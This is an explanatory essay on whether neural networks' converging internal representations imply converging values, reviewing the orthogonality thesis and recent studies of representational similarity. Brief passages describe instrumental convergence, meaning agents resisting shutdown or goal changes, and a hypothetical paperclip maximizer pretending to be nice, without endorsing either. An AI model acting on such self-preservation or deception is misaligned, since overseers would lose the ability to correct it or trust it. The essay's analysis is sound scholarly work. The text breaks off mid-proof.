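# Convergent representations and convergent values in AI models

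## What is the argument from shared representations to shared values?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which its developers tune by running it on examples. Some networks recognise objects in photographs, and others, called large language models, read and write text. Two networks that learn from different data end up with different numbers, but researchers have found that they often arrange what they have learned in similar ways. Some studies report that this similarity grows as networks become more capable. A smaller body of research reports a seemingly similar trend in preferences, with more capable language models making more similar choices when researchers ask them to choose between outcomes.

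The argument is that if capable systems are all arriving at one picture of the world, they may also be arriving at one set of values. This matters in AI safety because it challenges the influential view that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. Whether the inference works depends a good deal on what "representation" and "values" mean.

It also depends on how developers train a language model. In pre-training, as the AI company Anthropic explains in *The persona selection model* (2026), the model learns to predict how a document continues from its opening. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Anthropic compares pre-training to learning to play every kind of character, including villains and philosophers, and post-training to putting one of them, the Assistant that users talk to, on stage. Two models could therefore have similar values because they were trained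 on similar text, or because their developers wanted similar Assistants.

### What a representation is

When a neural network takes in a word or a picture, each of its artificial neurons produces a number, called its activation. The numbers from one layer, written in order, form a list, or vector, which is the network's representation of the input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a representation as a function *f* that assigns to each input *x* a vector *f*(*x*) of *n* real numbers. We can treat this vector as a point in a space with *n* dimensions. Modern networks have thousands of neurons in a layer, so we can't picture the space, but distance in it means much the same as distance on a map. In a language model, for example, the point for "dog" is fairly close to those for "pet" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses"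 (*Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, Quanta Magazine, 2026).

Three words and two neurons are enough to show how researchers compare one network with another. Suppose two networks hold these vectors:

| Word | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (9, 2) | (−2, 9) |
| cat | (8, 3) | (−3, 8) |
| jellyfish | (1, 7) | (−7, 1) |

The columns look unrelated when compared number by number, but this means little because the first neuron in A has no reason to do the same job as the first neuron in B. Researchers can instead compare how the words lie relative to each other inside each network. Huh and colleagues measure this with the inner product, which is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In network A, "dog" and "cat" score 9×8 + 2×3 = 78, "cat" and "jellyfish" score 29, and "dog" and "jellyfish" score 23. Network B gives the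 same three scores because its points are A's points after a quarter turn. So the two networks represent these three words in the same way, although they have no vectors in common.

Real networks match less closely than this. Representational convergence is the claim that the match gets closer, and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis adds that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on one shared statistical model of reality.

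Distance in a representation space reflects how similar things are and doesn't determine which of them are valuable. For example, the closeness of cats to dogs in that space doesn't establish whether having more cats would make the world better.

### World models and goals

A world model is what a system has learned about how its environment works, including what follows from each action. A goal ranks outcomes as better or worse. Decision theory has a formula in which the two sit side by side. If an action can lead to several outcomes *o*, its expected utility is

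EU(action) = Σ P(*o* | action) × U(*o*)

where P is the probability of an outcome given the action and U is a number for how much the agent values that outcome. The world model supplies the probabilities and the goal supplies the utilities. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, call the world model an agent's descriptive dimension and the utility function its evaluative dimension.

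Suppose seeding the clouds would raise the chance of rain on Saturday from 20 to 70 per cent. Seeding would raise expected utility from 2 to 7 for a farmer who values rain at 10 and a dry day at 0. It would lower expected utility from 8 to 3 for a couple planning an outdoor wedding, who value rain at 0 and a dry day at 10. The farmer and the couple agree on every fact about the weather and differ only in their utility function, U, so a better forecast would not resolve their disagreement.

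The AI theorist Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Orthogonality Thesis*. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a factual question, and the answer is the same for a person who makes them for money and a machine that makes them for their own sake.

The person also pursues paperclips as a means to something else, which makes them an instrumental goal, whereas the machine pursues them for their own sake, which makes them a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines artificial agents with final goals as peculiar as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating digits of pi indefinitely. Each of these agents has a reason to stay in operation, since a machine that is switched off can't count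 sand, and a reason to stop anyone from changing its final goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. We should therefore expect agents with good world models to agree on many instrumental goals regardless of their final goals, so this agreement is weak evidence that they share final goals.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's paper also named the orthogonality thesis, which the argument from representations challenges. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, so a good world model is a large part of it. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

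The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* restates the thesis as the claim that highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal can exist. It uses "convergence" for the rival view that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the possibility claim from stronger readings also in use, which hold that unfriendly AI is substantially likely and that intelligence and motivation are almost entirely independent.

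A claim about what is possible is hard to refute with examples of what exists. Even if every model now in use had the same final goals, a model with different ones might still be possible.

### The argument in two versions

Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, fitted a utility to each outcome, and found that the fitted utilities of more capable models were more alike. They hypothesise that pre-training data is a driving factor. In one sentence, they compare the two kinds of convergence, saying that descriptive representations tend to converge with scale and "so too may" evaluative ones.

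The parallel is looser than its wording suggests, because Huh and colleagues compare vectors inside networks, while Mazeika and colleagues compare utilities inferred from the models' answers. Mazeika and colleagues also report that a probe, a simple predictor trained on a model's internal vectors, can estimate those utilities, so the vectors contain evaluative information. But the convergence the researchers measured is between the fitted utilities, and two models could rank outcomes alike through different internal processes.

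One way to spell out the thought is as an analogy:

1. As networks become more capable, they represent the world more alike.
2. Certain causes produce this likeness, among them overlapping training data and the need to do many tasks at once.
3. The same causes act on what networks value.
4. So the values of more capable networks will grow more alike too.

Mazeika and colleagues seem to have this version in mind, since they name a common cause. The argument depends mostly on step 3. Huh and colleagues propose that few representations are good enough for many tasks, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that networks lean towards simple solutions. These explain why a network that has to get things right ends up with one representation rather than another. For the analogy to hold, something must narrow the range of values in a comparable way, or the networks must pick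 up values from the same text that gives them their knowledge. The effect must also survive post-training, where each developer shapes its own model.

Even if all that is true, the conclusion is about networks as people build them now, and it might not hold for a developer who used different text or post-training. Bostrom's version of the orthogonality thesis could still be true. Bostrom himself thought that an agent's goals might be predictable through what he called inheritance, and gave the example of a digital copy of a human brain that keeps the original's motives.

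The other version treats the link as an implication:

1. As networks become more capable, they represent the world more alike.
2. Networks that represent the world alike share a world model.
3. Systems that share a good enough world model come to share final goals.
4. So the final goals of more capable networks will grow more alike.

Step 2 needs some defence, because a world model includes what follows from actions, and two networks can arrange the same words or pictures in similar ways but predict different results from the same action. Step 3 needs much more, because it requires that knowing enough about the world brings an agent to care about particular things, whatever it cared about before. David Hume denied that belief alone can do this. He held that a belief can move someone to act only if they already have some desire. Bostrom draws support from Hume but does not depend on him. He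 points out that his own position would hold if an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override whatever motivation its beliefs produced.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson nonetheless defends the implication in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). He writes that education has made people better at reaching their goals and has "also improved their goals", and he gives the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women as examples. He finds it strange that a machine could master human moral philosophy in order to deceive people, yet never use what it learned to question its own goal of making paperclips. Aaronson grants that such a machine is possible, but he rejects orthogonality "in its practically-relevant version" because he thinks it would normally take effort to separate intelligence and goals to that degree. His evidence comes from human beings, though, who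 start out with similar desires. Learning may improve people's goals by showing them what those desires commit them to, in which case it would not improve the goals of an agent that lacked those desires.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. An intelligent system cannot examine every possible action. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has some 4 × 10^88 sequences, and there are 10^2000 ways to fill a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The system therefore has to select what is relevant before it starts calculating, and Heylighen argues that both animals and language models use values to do this. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb these values from human text together with their knowledge.

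Heylighen makes two claims, which support different versions of the argument. The first is that intelligence needs values in order to find what is relevant. This is a claim about intelligence as such, so it would suit the implication, but it shows at most that an intelligent system needs some values. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips, for example, would need a good sense of what is relevant to paperclips. The second claim is that models share the same values because they learn from human writing. This supports the analogy, which also relies on a shared source.

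### Three senses of "shared values"

Both versions end in a claim about values, and two systems can share values in at least three senses. They may both know what people value, state the same preferences when asked, or act on the same final goals.

An honest fundraiser and a con artist who work the same street both know what donors care about, and the con artist may know it better. If a passer-by asked them which charities matter most, they would give the same answers. But the con artist keeps the donations instead of passing them on to a charity.

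A system's knowledge of what people value is part of its world model. To predict human writing well, it has to learn many facts about people, such as that they prefer health to illness. If representations converge at all, this knowledge should converge too, without any further premise about goals. But a system can know what people value and be completely indifferent to it. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer can predict with extreme accuracy what humans will say about right and wrong without this affecting its goals.

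Researchers collect a model's stated preferences by offering it two outcomes and asking which it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues rely mainly on this method, which they distinguish from studying revealed preferences, the ones shown by an agent's choices. A stated preference may reflect a final goal, or it may reflect what the model has learned that an Assistant is supposed to answer. It may also be a means to some other goal. Yudkowsky thinks a clever paperclip maximizer would find strategies such as "pretend to be nice (for now)".

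Acting on the same final goals is the sense of shared values that matters most for safety and is hardest to observe. It would show in what systems do across many situations, including ones where goals that usually lead to the same actions lead to different ones. The implication is a claim about final goals from the start. The analogy can stop at stated preferences, and extending it to final goals requires a further reason to think that a model's answers reveal what it would pursue.

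## Do networks represent the world more alike as they become more capable?

Both versions of the argument assume that networks represent the world more alike as they become more capable. The best-known evidence comes from Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. In 2026 several groups repeated their measurements with corrections for chance, larger datasets and newer models, and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Much of the conflict comes from how each group scored similarity, so the scores need explaining before the results.

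### Two ways to score similarity

Nearest-neighbour overlap compares lists of neighbours. Researchers give two networks the same *n* items, find the *k* items closest to each one inside each network, and work out what share of the two lists is the same. The score is the average over all items:

overlap = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*)| / *k*

Here *N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) is the set of the *k* nearest neighbours of item *i* in network A. A score of 1 means the two networks have the same neighbours for every item, and a score of 0 means they have no neighbours in common for any item.

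We can work one out by hand with five words. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose each network represents each word with a single number, so the words lie along a line, and let *k* = 2.

| Word | Position in A | Two nearest in A | Position in B | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | cat, goldfish | 0 | cat, canoe | 1 of 2 |
| cat | 1 | dog, goldfish | 1 | dog, canoe | 1 of 2 |
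| goldfish | 4 | jellyfish, cat | 6 | canoe, jellyfish | 1 of 2 |
| jellyfish | 6 | goldfish, canoe | 9 | goldfish, canoe | 2 of 2 |
| canoe | 9 | jellyfish, goldfish | 4 | goldfish, cat | 1 of 2 |

The overlap is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.6, which is only slightly above chance. Each word has only four possible neighbours, so two lists picked at random would match by half on average. In general the chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), or about *k*/*n*. For ten neighbours among 1,024 items it is roughly 0.01, so a score of 0.16 there is far more impressive than 0.6 here.

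Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of items and not only the closest ones. For each network, researchers fill in a table with the inner product of every pair and then centre it, which means subtracting averages so that a general tendency towards high or low values doesn't count. They multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by a number that makes any table score 1 against itself:

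CKA = Σ *K*<sub>ij</sub>*L*<sub>ij</sub> / √(Σ *K*<sub>ij</sub>² × Σ *L*<sub>ij</sub>²)

*K* and *L* are the centred tables. When each network has only one number per word, as in the example, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two lists of positions. Here it is about 0.42, compared with a chance level of 0.25.

CKA depends on how far the dog is from the canoe, whereas overlap ignores distances once the lists are made. Huh and colleagues preferred overlap because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. They also report trying CKA first and seeing only a very weak trend, even among models that handle the same kind of data. Their reason is sensible, but the strength of the trend depended on the measure they chose.

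### The 2024 measurements

In their first test, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. They counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model could solve, grouped the models by that number, and measured the overlap within each group on 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a dataset of scenes, with *k* = 10. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while those of the weak models varied a good deal.

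Of the 78 models in the sample, 49 were small networks of a single design, trained by the same method on different image collections, some of them synthetic. Many of the weaker models may therefore have been trained on synthetic images, so some of the trend could reflect differences in training data rather than capability.

The second test avoids much of this problem by comparing language models with vision models. The two kinds of model can't take the same input, so the test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the vision model each image and the language model its caption. If the two models represent the world alike, the images that the vision model places closest to a given image should be the ones whose captions the language model places closest to that image's caption.

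The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that matched vision more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. The match is striking because most of the vision models had learned from images without captions. The exceptions were the CLIP models, which learn to pair images with text, and they aligned more closely with the language models than the other vision models did.

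However, the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbours were the same. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the models.

Later measurements suggest that a good part of this similarity is real. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, used the same kind of Wikipedia pairs with more recent models. A language model and a vision model scored 0.143 at best, while two vision models reached 0.538 and two language models about 0.5. With better captions from other datasets, the scores between language and vision models rose above 0.3. That is higher than the score between CLIP's image and text halves, which its developers trained to match, but well below the score for two models of the same kind.

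### Correcting for chance

Bigger networks can score higher on measures of similarity even when their representations are not similar. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) traced this to a network's width (how many numbers each layer produces) and depth (how many layers it has), which usually grow together.

Width matters because wide networks can look similar by chance. With about a thousand items and vectors several thousand numbers long, the similarity tables of two unrelated networks partly match by accident. Gröger and colleagues show that the chance level of CKA grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of items. Nearest-neighbour overlap is mostly unaffected, since its chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1) however wide the network is.

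Depth affects both measures. Researchers don't know in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every pair and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600, so the deeper pair has more chances to score high by luck.

The correction that Gröger and colleagues propose is to shuffle the data. They pair each image with a random caption, recompute the scores, including the search for the best layers, and repeat this many times. Any similarity that remains after shuffling must be accidental. They take the score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled runs exceed as a threshold, and rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

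corrected score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Scores below the threshold count as 0. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, for example, becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model on the Wikipedia data. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that concentrates on very close items showed no similarity after the correction, so the models seemed to share neighbours but not the distances to them. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on local neighbourhoods and not on one global arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, because networks with the same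 global arrangement would also have the same neighbourhoods.

A correlation of 0.45 is still a positive trend, though much weaker. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) also reports a problem with the correction itself. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer because some layers spread their items over many more directions than others. The layers with the highest chance level tend to determine the threshold, but the best real score may come from different layers.

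Suppose a small model's best score is 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large model's best score is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so corrected similarity falls with size even though raw similarity rises. However, the threshold of 0.30 may be unrelated to the layers that scored 0.50.

Shi and colleagues found that this happens in real models. They measured how consistently CKA rises with size within a family of language models, on a scale from −1 (always falls) to 1 (always rises). Correcting the best layer score had these effects:

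| Family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, either in the middle of the network or at the end, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. The trend also held under a version of CKA whose chance level is zero by construction. The samples are small, and LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for statistical significance. But the results undermine the inference that global convergence was an artefact of size. Shi and colleagues claim only that the question is open, not that they have shown global convergence is real.

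Language models produce a few extremely large activations, which Huh and colleagues cut down before comparing networks. In a side result, Shi and colleagues skipped that step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, and the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in nearest-neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. This result covers only one model family at one depth, but it shows that a fairly technical change in how researchers prepare the data can reverse the trend even in nearest-neighbour overlap, the measure that survives the correction for chance.

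### Larger comparison sets

Another worry is that 1,024 items are too few. In a small collection, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, because there is nothing closer. Two networks can then give a picture the same neighbours just because there are so few candidates.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the networks more items to choose from. When the number of items rose from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

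Their example of a car illustrates the problem. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car, and both networks will find it. In a large one, the vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the two matches differ even though both are good.

The chance level also falls as the collection grows, so 0.008 is still far above chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that chance is the wrong comparison, because two networks with the same representation would have the same neighbours however large the collection was. They also found that the overlap doesn't collapse for every pair of networks. With the same enlargement, two language models or two vision models kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62.

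The result changes if *k* grows with the collection. In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1 per cent. When Koepke and colleagues kept *k* at 1 per cent (150,000 neighbours out of 15 million), the overlap between language and vision stayed about the same. The tendency for stronger language models to match vision better, which had disappeared at *k* = 10, also returned at one million items. They conclude that networks trained on images and networks trained on text learn the same broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. On this view, the "local" neighbourhood similarity that Gröger and colleagues found to persist was not very local, since ten neighbours out of a thousand can only reveal coarse structure.

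Shi and colleagues object that the fall comes at least partly from a change of scale. When the collection grows but *k* stays at 10, networks are compared over shorter and shorter distances, so the two scores measure different things. Koepke and colleagues make much the same point themselves. The important question is whether the fall is larger for some pairs of networks than for others.

Shi and colleagues' measurements suggest that language and vision models agree mainly at a coarse level. The team measured how much each item's 10 nearest neighbours overlapped between models, then enlarged the set of captioned photographs 64-fold, from 256 to 16,384. Overlap due purely to chance would have fallen about 64-fold. The typical score for language and vision models fell about elevenfold, from 0.091 to 0.0085. The reported rates imply a fall of a little over twofold for pairs of vision models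 and almost none for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. A change of scale alone doesn't explain why the score falls so much more between language and vision models than between two vision models.

Perhaps the captions are the problem. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" leaves out most of what is in the picture, and a language model can't represent details missing from its input. Huh and colleagues had already found that more detailed captions raise the overlap. Koepke and colleagues tried descriptions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. Similarity rose with length but stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

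The size of the remaining gap between language and vision models depended on the measure. Koepke and colleagues used the similarity between two vision models as a ceiling. The similarity between language and vision models reached 83 to 92 per cent of that ceiling on CKA, which mostly reflects a few broad differences between items. It reached only 51 to 58 per cent on representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items by distance in each network and correlates the two rankings. This is good evidence that missing information explains only part of the gap.

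In real data, one picture can have many correct captions and one caption can fit many pictures, which the original test also left out. When Koepke and colleagues added extra matching captions or images, overlap fell again. They treat this as a weakness of the measure and not as evidence that the networks differ, which seems right. In a vision model, a picture's nearest neighbour may be another picture that fits the same caption, and the score would count this as a failure.

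### Does the trend continue in newer models?

The models in the original test are now old, so Koepke and colleagues tested whether the trend continues in their successors. They measured 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs, fitted a line to the models that Huh and colleagues had used, and checked whether it predicted the scores of stronger ones.

When ability was measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning, the trend line overestimated how similar the newer models would be to vision models. Its predictions were worse than guessing the newer models' average score every time. The line still had some predictive value when ability was measured by how well models predict text or complete everyday descriptions. Excluding post-trained models made no difference to the flattening of the trend.

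Herbst and colleagues replied in November 2026 that the problem was the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often say little about the picture. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general knowledge test and similarity to vision was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with DOCCI, a dataset of long, careful descriptions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after they shortened the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length wasn't the explanation. The difference seems to come from whether the text describes what is visible.

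Both results could be true. The 21 models range from BLOOMZ, an early and fairly weak family, to much newer ones, and a correlation over that range can be strong even if the curve flattens near the top. The trend was also stronger for a test of school science (0.73) but not statistically significant for a test of mathematical word problems. This makes sense if networks learn about objects and scenes, but not arithmetic, from both images and text.

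Captions can distort the trend in a subtler way, because two people describing the same scene will mention different things, and some language models are more sensitive than others to such differences. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, used several captions of the same scene to estimate this effect and remove it. In the Pythia family, similarity to vision models on single captions fell as the language models grew, mostly because the larger ones were less consistent across captions. After correction, whether similarity rose or fell with size depended on the dataset. The correction also changed how the models ranked. A sentence encoder with 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored higher than every 7-billion-parameter model on single captions, but after correction it scored lower than the Pythia models on a set of video clips.

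A small text model can resemble vision models more closely than a much larger one does. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text encoder with 109 million parameters that scored 0.184 on similarity to vision models, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. The small encoder had learned from text that accompanies images on the web, by a method other than predicting the next word. Similarity to vision models is therefore at best a loose sign of capability, and the reasons for convergence need to be examined separately.

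### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure, nearest-neighbour overlap, with a global one, CKA. The two also differ in that nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which items are related, while CKA depends on how similar they are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these differences.

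To get a global measure that ignores distances, You and colleagues built a minimum spanning tree for each network. Such a tree joins all the items as if with string, using as little string as possible while leaving a path between any two items. They then counted how many links the two trees had in common.

Across the same 204 pairs of language and vision models, this global measure behaved much like nearest-neighbour overlap. The similarity it measured remained after the correction for chance and generally rose with model size. You et al. then made both measures stricter by reducing the credit for a shared link when its length differed between the networks. A 10 per cent difference in length removes about 9 per cent of the credit at the most lenient setting, about 61 per cent at the next, and nearly all of it at the one after that.

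The scores had to fall as the penalty grew, so the fall means little. The trend with size also flattened for both measures, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

The global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues note that a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared, so the supposedly global measure was mostly counting nearest neighbours again. The remaining links matched more often than chance would predict in nearly all pairs, so there is some shared structure at larger scales, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that it grows with model size.

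They propose more broadly that the conflicting studies apply tests of different strength. If two networks have all the same distances between items, they must also rank those distances in the same order, and if they rank them in the same order, they must have the same nearest neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse. Two networks can pass the test for neighbours and fail the test for distances, so a study that reports convergence and one that denies it can both be right about the same pair.

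On this account, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims a stronger form of similarity than its experiments mostly show. Huh and colleagues' idealised learners end up with the same distances between all the things they represent, while the experiments with real models mostly show a growing overlap in which things are nearest neighbours. This seems a fair description of the evidence, and it doesn't imply that any measurements were wrong.

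### Language models compared with each other

Most of these studies compare language with vision because any match between the two is surprising. But similarity among language models matters more for the question of values, since the utilities fitted in Mazeika and colleagues' study all came from language models.

Language models are clearly more like each other than they are like vision models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compared 23 language models from five families on 1,456 common English words, measuring similarity with a version of CKA that corrects for network width. Models from different families scored 0.76 on their ordinary activations and 0.78 on the internal direction that most encourages a model to produce each word. Shuffling the words brought the score close to 0. The similarity of these directions rose with model size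 up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off. Current models are much larger, so this result gives little reason to expect further convergence from size alone, at least on single words.

Single words are an easy test, because almost any competent model puts "dog" nearer to "cat" than to "parliament". In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) used whole sentences from the web and asked at what distance models agree. Their 16 models included recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and older ones such as GPT-2.

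Ordinary RSA, which here correlates two models' rankings of all the distances between sentences, gave an average correlation of about 0.53. The correlation was lower when the calculation included only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest neighbours in at least one of the models. It was about 0.10 with neighbourhoods of half a per cent of the sentences, and about 0.31 with neighbourhoods of 20 per cent. So the models had a similar overall layout but ranked the distances between similar sentences quite differently.

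We would expect some of this drop from any correlation over a narrow range. When sentences are all close together, their distances differ little, so a small disagreement between models can change their order. Wu and Khosla show with an artificial example that the score can also rise in small neighbourhoods, so the method doesn't always produce a drop. Still, the score of 0.10 may make the models look more different than they are.

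This result is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' finding that neighbourhoods converged. Wu and Khosla measured the level of agreement and found it higher across the whole layout than among close neighbours, while Gröger and colleagues measured the trend and found that agreement on neighbours rises with capability more reliably than global agreement does. For example, if weak models had a correlation of 0.02 among neighbours and 0.53 overall, and strong models had 0.10 and 0.53, only agreement among neighbours would be growing, but it would still be much lower than overall agreement.

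The studies also differed in which models they compared and how they measured similarity. Gröger and colleagues counted the neighbours shared by language and vision models, while Wu and Khosla compared the order of distances across language models. A sentence can have the same ten nearest neighbours in two models, but in a completely different order.

There is a more serious conflict with Koepke and colleagues, who report very close agreement among language models on fine distinctions. They gave six language models descriptions of pictures from the same ImageNet category, and the models' rankings of the distances between descriptions had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The set-ups differ in several ways. Descriptions of pictures vary in fewer respects than sentences from the web, and Wu and Khosla included some much older models. It isn't clear which difference matters most. For now, it isn't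 safe to conclude either that language models share their fine structure or that they don't.

Wu and Khosla also tested what the agreement depends on by changing the sentences given to one of the two models. Replacing sentences with paraphrases barely reduced the agreement, from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the word order cut it to 0.22. Adding or removing a negation, as in "Nobody is riding the bicycle" and "A person is riding the bicycle", reduced it from 0.43 to 0.18. But swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", made almost no difference. Even lists of made-up words produced a correlation of 0.31, so part of the similarity has little to do with meaning.

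The result on swapped roles is directly relevant to values, because moral judgements depend heavily on whether a guard attacked a prisoner or a prisoner attacked a guard. Two models can have a high similarity score and still treat that difference in different ways. Both may represent it clearly, since the score depends mostly on larger contrasts between sentences, such as what they are about, and a clear distinction can have little effect on the overall layout.

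### How much of the premise can be relied on

Coarse agreement between models' representations is well supported, and none of the critics disputes it. Language and vision models share far more neighbours than chance would produce, and the overlap persists in collections of millions of items as long as the neighbourhoods grow in proportion to the collection. Agreement between language models is even stronger.

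The evidence for fine-grained agreement is much weaker. Such agreement between language and vision models mostly disappears when it is tested on enough items, and longer captions don't restore it. The two most relevant studies of agreement between language models have conflicting results.

Both versions of the argument require networks to become more alike as they become more capable, and whether they do depends on the measure. In older model families, neighbour overlap usually rises with capability, even after correction for chance. Whether global similarity also rises depends on how researchers make that correction. Among newer models, the answer varies with the captions and the test of ability. Anyone who says that networks are converging should therefore specify in what respect and over which models.

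The safest version of the premise is that capable networks divide the world into much the same broad kinds of thing. This is a weaker claim than that they share a single model of reality, and it leaves a lot of room for differences that could matter to values. For example, two networks may both place robbery close to theft and far from gardening, but differ on which of two robberies they place closer to murder.

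## Would the causes of that convergence also act on goals?

The analogy between representations and values works only if the causes that make networks' representations alike also act on their goals. The three causes that Huh and colleagues propose (many tasks, larger networks and a preference for simple solutions) all require training to favour some representations over others. A network that represents dogs as egg-laying animals will predict sentences about dogs badly, and training will correct the error, but it is much less clear what would correct a goal.

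### The three pressures

Each task a network learns rules out some representations that the other tasks allow, so networks that can do many tasks have less room to differ. A network that only has to distinguish animals from vehicles can give dogs, goldfish and jellyfish nearly the same vector. If it also has to identify which animals live in water, it must separate dogs from goldfish, and if it has to identify which ones have backbones, it must separate goldfish from jellyfish. Huh and colleagues treat learning to predict text as learning a large set of tasks.

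Size matters because a small network may be unable to express the best representation. Two small networks will then end up with different approximations to it, while two large ones can both reach it. *An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* gives a statistical version of this idea. As the amount of data grows, networks with enough capacity have to learn the same function, the one that best fits the data, so their representations align. The paper also proves that networks of different capacity learn different representations, and that the gap widens exponentially with more data.

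A large network could also fit its data in many needlessly complicated ways. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks tend to find simple fits even when developers don't penalise complexity, and that this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

Some pressure of this kind seems necessary, because two systems can make the same predictions by different means. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, proves that two transducers (simple world models that keep a hidden state, take in actions and put out observations) can make identical predictions even if their internal structures don't match even approximately. But if transducers are linear and as small as possible, all those with nearly the same predictions map onto one common transducer with only a small error.

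### Why different senses could lead to the same similarities

Huh and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised world, a network that learns from pictures and one that learns from words must end up with the same similarities. The proof has four steps:

1. The world is a sequence of separate events, and each sense produces one observation of each event.
2. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random.
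3. The network does this best when the inner product of two vectors equals, up to a constant, a quantity called pointwise mutual information (PMI).
4. If no two events produce the same observation, then observations occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, so PMI is the same for every sense.

PMI measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a* and *b* together) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

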